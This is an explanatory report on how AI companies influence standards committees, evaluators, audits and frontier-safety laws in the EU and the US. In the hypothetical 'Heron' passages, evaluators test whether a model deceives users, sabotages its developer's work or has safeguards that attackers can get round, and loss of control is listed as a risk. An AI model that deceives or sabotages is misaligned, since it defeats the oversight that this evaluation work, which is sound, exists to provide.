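# How AI Developers Shape Technical Standards and Evaluation Bodies

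## Who writes AI standards and who tests AI systems

People who rely on an AI system need some way to tell whether it is safe and works as promised. Technical standards set out how a company should build, manage or test a system. Evaluation bodies, which may be private or public, test AI systems or check developers' claims about their safety. Employees of AI companies sit on committees that draft standards, and many evaluation bodies could do little without the companies' models, money or cooperation.

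### Kinds of standard

A standard, in the broad sense, is an agreed written specification for building, measuring, managing or testing something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies in Geneva, define it more narrowly as a document for common and repeated use that a recognised body has approved by consensus. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi's study based on 50 interviews with standards experts, uses the narrow definition because the broad one covers almost any governance document. The narrow definition excludes much of what people call standards in conversation. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a well-known AI Risk Management Framework, but *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), also from NIST, distinguishes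 such voluntary guidance from standards.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a formal standard, meaning that a recognised standards organisation adopted it under published procedures. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI released it in December 2023. A company that follows it must assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to the policy institute CEPA, though some cover only parts of a company's AI operations. Private certification firms, not ISO, inspect the companies. Certification applies to a company's management process and does not guarantee that products such as ChatGPT give correct answers.

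A de facto standard becomes the norm through wide market use rather than formal adoption. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, spread this way after its release in November 2024, as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it. Companies seldom need outside pressure to adopt such a standard. Roberts and Ziosi compare it to railway gauges, where everyone has a reason to agree because trains can't run on track that doesn't match. Standards meant to reduce harm to other people lack this incentive, so companies usually adopt them only when a law or a customer requires it or their reputation is at stake.

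The law can encourage companies to follow a standard without making it compulsory. EN 18286 describes a quality management system for providers of "high-risk" AI, the European Union's term for systems used in areas such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026. It is a harmonised standard, meaning that the European Commission requested it and that a company following it is presumed to comply with the law. That presumption began only when the Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the presumption covers Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, the article on quality management.

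The people who draft a harmonised standard have real influence over what the law means in practice, because a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply and otherwise has to make its own case to a regulator. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) goes too far, though, in saying that EN 18286 "changes everything". Providers may still show compliance by other means, and the EU has postponed some of its most demanding high-risk obligations until 2027 and 2028.

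The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), a set of answers to a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, explains why Europe did not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001. ISO's standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company can therefore have to look for quite different things under two documents with nearly the same title, so the choice between them is hardly a technical one.

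### One model from training to release

"Benchmark", "evaluation" and "audit" are easier to tell apart with an example. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time, is building a model called Heron.

While training Heron, the company's engineers test it on benchmarks every few days. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems with known answers. Engineers use the scores to compare Heron with the previous week's version or with a rival model. Some benchmarks come from universities or from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, and others come from the company itself. At this stage, the company chooses the benchmarks and doesn't have to share the scores with anyone outside.

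Once training ends, the company's safety staff turn to questions they cannot answer with a fixed list of problems, such as whether Heron could help a criminal plan a cyberattack, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards will hold against someone determined to get round them. All of this work is evaluation, a term for any test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Evaluation methods include benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system and change their approach as they learn. The company's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, sets out which capabilities the staff look for and what the company will do if they find one.

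Outside evaluators may test a model before its release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has voluntary agreements with frontier developers that give it early access to test for national security risks. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work, and developers may also invite private evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators could only send models questions and read the answers, as an ordinary customer can. A few collaborations with government institutes had gone further, with access to models' written reasoning and companies' internal documents.

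An audit is an outside check of a developer's systems and practices against stated criteria, using information that is not public. Suppose the company publishes a report arguing that its model Heron is very unlikely to sabotage the company's own work. An evaluator would put Heron in situations where sabotage is possible and observe what it does. An auditor might do that too, but would also request the training records, interview staff and check whether the safeguards described in the report exist. Brundage and colleagues call this confirmation of particular claims "verification", and their frontier AI audit combines it with evaluation. They said that audits in their full sense did not yet exist, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate examines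 the company's management system, and a company could pass it without the auditor testing Heron.

On release day the company publishes a system card, which summarises the tests, and customers and academics start running their own. A software firm that builds a hiring tool on Heron and sells it in Europe becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so EN 18286 matters more directly to that firm than to Heron's maker. Heron keeps changing after release, so a test from the spring may describe a version that nobody is using by the autumn. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments covered systems at a single point in time, and that companies frequently updated their systems without giving assessors access to test them again.

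### Who pays, and who can compel

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) explains that standards organisations such as ISO and IEC earn part of their income by selling copies of their standards, and have no power to make anyone follow them until a legislator or regulator writes a standard into a rule. National delegations with equal votes decide what the standards contain. Most of the cost is the working time of the experts who draft them, which their employers generally pay for.

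Industry consortia such as MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, get most of their funding from member companies' fees and cannot make legally binding rules. Roberts and Ziosi found that the consortia's guidance and benchmarks still often serve the same purpose as formal standards, because these groups move faster than ISO and work more closely with the companies concerned.

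Private evaluators depend on grants, client fees, or both. Their only real power is to publish their findings, as far as their contracts allow. Certification firms charge the companies they inspect and can withhold a certificate. National accreditation bodies oversee these firms. In January 2026, the UK's accreditor made the British Standards Institution the first body approved under its scheme to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

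Taxpayers fund the government institutes, most of which can test and advise but cannot regulate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the three earliest institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, all lacked regulatory power. At the time, the British institute had a budget of about £100 million and the American one had $10 million. The EU's AI Office does much of the same work but also has regulatory powers under the AI Act.

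### The case for company involvement and the case against

Every one of these bodies needs access, information, skilled people or money that developers have. An outside tester cannot examine an unreleased model unless the company gives it access, and only the company knows in detail what data the model was trained on. Governments struggle to hire and keep people with the necessary skills. In standards work, money mostly pays for people's time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours.

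This dependence is arguably a reason to involve the companies closely. People who have never built or run a large model are likely to write requirements that nobody can meet, or tests that measure the wrong thing. Speed also matters, since an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and several generations of models can be released in that time. Cooperation has also allowed the British and American institutes to test models before release and find safety problems that the developers then fixed. US policy goes further and treats industry leadership as the proper arrangement. NIST champions an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary" approach, with government agencies as one set of stakeholders among many.

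The opposite reading starts from an old principle, that the party under test should not set the test. A developer wants to release its product soon and at low cost, and a lax standard helps with both. Brundage and colleagues point to aviation, where excessive self-certification played a part in the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, and to Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. (Several of their co-authors work for AI evaluators, which stand to gain if audits become routine, but the history does not depend on them.)

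The European dispute over the AI Act's standards shows both readings of the same facts. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants in the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. The European Commission accepted that industry had the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that the count was incomplete because the committee had more than 200 registered experts, but it had no official breakdown. According to the Commission's reply to the later inquiry, Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated the work, and it also wanted consultants to disclose their clients. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European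 Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the Ombudsman found no maladministration. She judged that the Commission does review the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

Neither side disputes that company engineers know things the committees need. How much influence that knowledge should give them is less clear, and seems to depend on the question. Engineers' views should count for a lot on how to measure a model's error rate, but technical expertise is of limited help in deciding how large a gap in error rates between men and women is acceptable. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees cited the American "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring process may be discriminatory if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. The interviewee said a standard built on that rule would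 be illegal to deploy in Britain.

Keeping the companies at a distance also has a drawback, because outsiders without access can test only what any customer can see. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an arrangement like financial auditing, in which private auditors do the work while public authorities set minimum requirements and punish negligence. The weak point is that auditors may not stay independent of companies that control their access and perhaps their fees, and Brundage and colleagues say the scheme needs other ways of paying them.

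### Companies in different positions

The AI industry includes firms with different interests to protect. Closed frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their models' trained parameters private, so outsiders need their permission to test the models in depth. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from the formal standards bodies, with little time or incentive to learn their procedures. OpenAI does now hold a certificate for a standard that those bodies wrote.

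Open-weight developers, such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, let anyone download and run their trained models. Outsiders can then test a model without asking permission, but the developer cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them, so it may be unable to follow rules that assume such control. Chip and cloud suppliers such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services sell computing power and earn money from AI regardless of whose model is ahead.

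Small developers feel the cost of standards most. A large company can afford both an ISO certificate and the European equivalent, while a small vendor may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors for one. Influencing standards also takes time. One interviewee said a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in standards work. Businesses that deploy AI, such as banks, hospitals and employers, mostly buy models they cannot inspect, and a recognised certificate saves them some of the work of assessing those models. In other industries, a dominant buyer can make its suppliers get certified. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will happen easily in AI, where customers are spread across every sector.

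A company can belong to several groups. Google trains closed models, publishes open-weight ones, designs chips and rents out computing power. What suits one of these businesses may not suit another.

Institutional strategy, a concept the management scholar Thomas Lawrence developed in the 1990s, is an organisation's attempt to keep or change the rules, standards and membership of its field. The term covers lobbying for stricter tests as well as lobbying for none, and does not imply bad faith. AI companies can pursue institutional strategy by sitting on standards committees, writing safety frameworks that legislators later borrow, or releasing protocols and benchmarks that the rest of the market adopts. They can also set the terms on which private evaluators and government institutes get access to their models. Some now want a standards authority run by the industry itself.

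## Company representatives on formal standards committees

Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, any risk that a high-risk system still poses to health, safety or fundamental rights must be "acceptable". The Act sets no figure for this and leaves such details to harmonised standards, as EU product law has done since 1985 for goods like toys and medical devices. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU's earlier digital laws, including its data protection regulation, took a different approach. In Europe, the question of how much bias a hiring system may show goes to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. That question differs in kind from how easily a toy catches fire, which engineers can measure.

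*Bias baked in*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025, is the most detailed account of that committee. It is based on interviews with more than ten people active in the work. Several spoke anonymously, and Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so the interviews are better evidence of what can happen in the committee than of how often it happens.

### From request to citation

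On 22 May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The request left out ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, reportedly because US and Chinese companies had gained the most influence there. Companies do not write the request, but they can influence its scope when the committee, JTC 21, turns the ten headings into several dozen projects and decides whether an existing text is adequate for any of them. JTC 21 was two years old when the request was issued, and a company with staff to spare could have taken part since it was formed.

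Drafting takes place in five working groups. Experts join through a national standards body, usually for a fee, but they speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. "It often starts with an empty page," Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory. The group then calls for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it. The closer the standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. An organisation with no policy can only react to what others submit. It may also start late. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the documents. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards.

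An editor turns the contributions into a draft, and a convenor chairs the group and judges when it has reached consensus. Large companies do not hold all of these posts. In early 2025, a Microsoft employee was the editor of JTC 21's quality management standard. A year later, according to the European Commission, the convenor of the working group responsible for that standard came from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. StandICT.eu, an initiative that funds participants who need support, also lists one of its fellows as convenor on its *Artificial intelligence* page about the resulting standard, EN 18286.

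National delegations hold the votes on formal standards committees. Each national standards body sets its position through a "mirror committee" of its own members, and a multinational can join the mirror committee in every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment from another country's expert when both worked for the same company. Another participant heard people from seven countries make much the same point, then learned that they shared a line manager. In countries where a company has no office, it can pay a consultant, who does not have to tell the committee who the client is.

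Microsoft employees regularly head the German, British and Irish delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). A head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home, so Microsoft does not gain three votes, but its staff play a prominent part in reaching that position. The four organisations that EU law recognises as representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote.

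National bodies put draft standards out for public enquiry. For EN 18286, countries had 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, to vote and send comments, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment, as Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can comment through a national body. A company with people on several national mirror committees can argue for the same comment in each of them, while a small charity may struggle to file even one set of comments.

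A formal vote normally follows the enquiry. In October 2025, with the AI standards badly late, CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. If national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, there is no formal vote, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary". The change probably favours those who took part in drafting. The enquiry is an outsider's main chance to change a text, and by the time a comment is dealt with in the second version, companies will already have built their procedures around the first.

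Commission officials attend throughout, seven of them as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that by December the Commission had promised to assess each draft before its public enquiry. The final assessment uses a checklist that covers, for instance, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. For earlier standards the Commission relied on the consultancy EY, which has its own people on JTC 21, but it now assesses the AI standards in-house.

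If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal and the presumption of conformity begins. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it is then up to public authorities to prove that a company following the standard has broken the rules. National governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Companies have less of an advantage at this stage because officials make the decision. But the officials only check the text against the Act. If it meets the legal requirements, the Commission cannot rewrite the technical content, so many of the choices made in the working group will survive.

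### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from identifying one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for variations on "JTC21". It added people whom others had identified as members in posts, and a few more from conference profiles. It found 143 people in total.

| Employer | Members found | Share |
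|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55% of the members counted. The Commission has put the full membership at more than 200, so at least 57 people are uncounted. If the total is 200, the business share would be between 39% and 68%, depending on how many of the missing members came from business. Corporate Europe Observatory seems too confident in seeing no reason to suspect a bias in who reports membership online. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee.

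JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, the Commission had conceded that industry was in the majority. The questionnaire and Corporate Europe Observatory's count could both be right, because self-employed consultants may well have ticked "independent", and the business share in the Observatory's sample falls to 38% without the consultants. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on a platform closed to the public.

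The largest technology companies supplied a minority of the 54 company representatives. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for US firms, and civil society had the same number of representatives. Microsoft and IBM had four each, Amazon two and Google at least one. Huawei had four, the only representatives of Chinese companies. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, most of which had one representative each. On the three national committees that Corporate Europe Observatory could examine, business accounted for 56% of the French members, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

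A head count does not show who wrote a clause, who was paying a consultant, or whose objection the group accepted. If only five people do the writing, their identities matter far more than how the other members divide by affiliation. The count also does not show what anyone argued for. Philips and Amazon are both counted as companies, but they may want different standards.

Most of the companies named in the count, such as Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Intel, Qualcomm and Huawei, have long experience of standardisation. Among the companies that train frontier models, Google and Amazon sat on JTC 21 and Meta sat on the British mirror committee. Corporate Europe Observatory does not name OpenAI or Anthropic as participants, which fits what Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said about OpenAI's absence. Besides inexperience, one likely reason is that the standards requested from JTC 21 concern high-risk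 systems, while the Act deals with general-purpose models through a separate code of practice, in which a company like OpenAI has a more direct stake.

### Importing an international text

JTC 21 based some of its standards on existing international texts. ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, SC 42, and European bodies often adopt international standards whole. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions. Cooperation agreements give international work priority as long as it meets European legal and market requirements. A text that a company helps write in SC 42 can therefore become the starting point for a European standard. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Seven of those ISO/IEC standards had a named editor, and six of the editors worked for companies, including two from Microsoft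 and one from IBM.

SC 42 seems to be more of an industry body than JTC 21, though the evidence is thin. When Corporate Europe Observatory wrote about SC 42, the committee's chair was a vice president of Huawei's research arm, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of its working groups. People who attended both committees described SC 42 as made up almost entirely of large technology companies, but there are no recent membership figures to check this against. Europe's officially recognised consumer and worker organisations have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and attending would double the resources they need.

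One expert who sat on both committees said that SC 42's texts often contain recommendations where Europe needs requirements, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". The same expert objected to ISO's definition of risk, under which a company could weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit. The expert said nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21. The legal purpose of a harmonised standard offers some protection against weak texts, because recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. A company that wants legal certainty therefore has little use for a text weak enough for everyone to accept.

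US participants and large technology companies pushed for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to become the AI Act's standard on quality management, according to the expert who sat on both committees. The Microsoft employee who edited the European text had also edited 42001. Adopting it would have let companies use one management system worldwide. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that 42001 was a poor fit because it is about an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act is about products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what suited European law and departing from the rest. The Commission separately ruled 42001 unsuitable, and the result was EN 18286.

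This is the clearest case on record of large companies wanting a particular outcome from JTC 21, and they did not get it. ANEC, a small organisation that represents consumers in standardisation, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to the alternative, EN 18286, from the beginning. But the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies were stalling on purpose to keep the work at ISO. They offered no proof, and ETUC reported that the Commission blamed the programme's delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

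### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its objections to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 (complaint 2025/1974/MIK). It wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, with published affiliations and minutes.

The legal argument relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In 2024 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She found the Commission's position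 hard to reconcile with the case law, asked the Commission 13 questions, and requested to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work but resisted the proposed rules. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This last point is a good reason not to copy the whole rulebook, but it does not justify keeping affiliations secret, because experts can name their employers and still attend.

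In an annex to the reply, CEN and CENELEC said that working documents should stay within the bodies doing the work. They pointed to the public enquiry that is a normal part of making a European standard, and said that a JTC 21 website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers went beyond what was customary. The Commission also described its grants to the four recognised organisations, which come to roughly €4.2 million a year on average and have to cover all their standards work, from toys and machinery to AI.

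In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the court had never decided whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on what the Commission could legally demand of the standards bodies. In her decision of 25 November, she cleared the Commission but made suggestions for greater openness, which she publicised two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

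The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN and CENELEC, so it does not settle whether a few companies dominate JTC 21. Anjinho's finding that the Commission reviews standards in a meaningful way also came early, six weeks after the Commission first cited a standard for the AI Act.

### Late standards and common specifications

The Commission had wanted the standards finished in 2025, but in mid-2026 the one on logging, which covers the records a system keeps of its own operation, was still a draft (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026). An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the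 regulation lists late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons for the postponement.

The new dates are fixed, so further delay in JTC 21 will not move them automatically. The postponement still has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Companies that sell their systems before then therefore benefit from late standards, whoever caused the delay.

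Article 41 of the Act also lets the European Commission bypass the committees by issuing "common specifications", technical requirements that it adopts itself when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to interpret the Act's requirements on fundamental rights. If she is right, a public authority should make those decisions. Officials would then be accountable for the text, and the EU's rules on access to documents would apply to them directly. In February 2026 the Commission said it preferred to fill gaps with guidance and had no plans to write common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

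The Commission's reluctance to write the specifications itself is understandable. It has enough specialists to review drafts, but writing a full set is a larger job, and it would still need to ask companies how their systems work. Private standardisation also has a respectable record. Corporate Europe Observatory itself cites the historians Yates and Murphy, who credit committees of engineers with producing standards sooner than the market would have, when governments were rarely willing to set them. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, a critic of the AI process, grants that regulations would be even more complex if they had to contain every technical detail, but she objects to handing decisions about fundamental rights to standards bodies.

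Defenders of private standards usually argue that consensus stops any one participant from dictating the result. The participation figures partly support this. Four people out of 143 cannot outvote a committee, and the critics of 42001 had enough influence to stop it. But agreement among seven experts is reassuring only if they reached their views separately. Participants at JTC 21's meetings hear an expert's name and country but not the employer or client, so they cannot easily tell whether the experts did. Publishing affiliations would remove much of this difficulty, and the committee would not have to lose any engineers.

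On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation in general. Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that it would increase transparency, help small firms take part and cut the average time to develop a standard from about six years to four. It would also allow more use of alternatives to the standards bodies' texts. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree to it.

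## How company safety frameworks become codes and laws

The central duty in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, is to write a safety framework and follow it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois have the same central duty. Companies began publishing such frameworks in 2023, nearly two years before the first of these rules.

### From company policy to legal duty

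The idea came from an outside evaluator, METR (then called ARC Evals), which proposed in 2023 that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop and pitch the idea, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one aim was to create urgency, because a company that had declared a model unsafe without certain protections would hurry to build them.

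Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and thanked ARC Evals for its advice (Anthropic 2023). It loosely based the policy's AI Safety Levels on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. When a model reached a new level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards, and it promised to pause if it couldn't keep up. The British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before its Bletchley Park summit that November, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* restated the levels in reply.

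OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with prompting both frameworks "within a few months". That timing fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind, which published eight months after Anthropic and four days before a summit where it would have to promise a framework anyway.

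At that summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking the pledge, but the signatories included firms that had not yet published a framework, such as Amazon, Meta and Samsung.

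Other organisations were meanwhile working out what a typical framework contained. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in July 2023, described the usual components in November 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve policies that developers have now published. METR had also proposed the idea and advised the first company that adopted it, so the frameworks did not come from industry alone. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) draws openly on other organisations' work, citing the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Forum in a single footnote.

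The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's mandatory duties for general-purpose models. For the most capable models, the Code requires a safety framework and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

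Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

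According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the act has the same revenue threshold as SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, and their value will depend partly on who pays the auditors.

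### The bioweapons threshold in five texts

Nearly all of these documents mention help with biological weapons, so it is a good element to trace across them. OpenAI's April 2025 wording comes from *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a commentary published on AI Lab Watch. The RAISE Act appears here as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, before later amendments.

| Text | What crosses the line | What follows |
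|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | The model substantially raises the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | No release until thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe; a pause in training if security lags behind |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release |
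| RAISE Act, June 2025 | The model helps with a weapon that kills or seriously injures 100 people or does $1 billion of damage | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of such harm |
| EU Code, July 2025 | The model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the harm they can do | The company defines risk tiers and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| SB 53, September 2025 | The model gives expert-level help with a weapon and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | The company publishes its own thresholds and safeguards and must comply with them |

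Anthropic's baseline for judging a model's risks passed into California law almost unchanged. Anthropic compared its model with a world that had no such models, and a footnote excluded other companies' models from the baseline. Otherwise, each company could excuse its own risks by pointing to a rival's. SB 53 likewise excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". That source could be a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot.

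California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than Anthropic's first policy, which it built on. Anthropic's definition required thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. SB 53 covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and requires only that the model "materially contribute". An attack that killed 200 people would fall well short of Anthropic's definition but could easily meet the one in SB 53.

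SB 53 is weaker on what a developer must do if its tests suggest that a new model could, for example, guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company could not release such a model until it had the required safeguards and thorough red-teaming had found no risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53, the developer's obligations depend on its own framework. If the framework requires safeguards, the developer must apply them or risk a fine, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the revenue threshold. If the framework allows release, the developer can release the model and publish a summary of its assessment. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

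SB 53 leaves the most important decisions to the company, including how to test for expert-level help, where to set the threshold and which safeguards are enough. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require the company to use one.

There is a decent reason for leaving this much open. Anthropic admits that its thresholds are far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If the company that wrote the threshold can't tell whether its model has crossed it, a legislature would probably have done no better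 with a fixed test in a statute. The same uncertainty would make it hard for an Attorney General to prove that a company had ignored its own threshold.

### The frameworks after the laws

All three leading developers have changed their frameworks since lawmakers drew on them. While California was finishing its bill, Anthropic was using version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025. That version allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the next threshold or if the matching safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned some of its toughest measures, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

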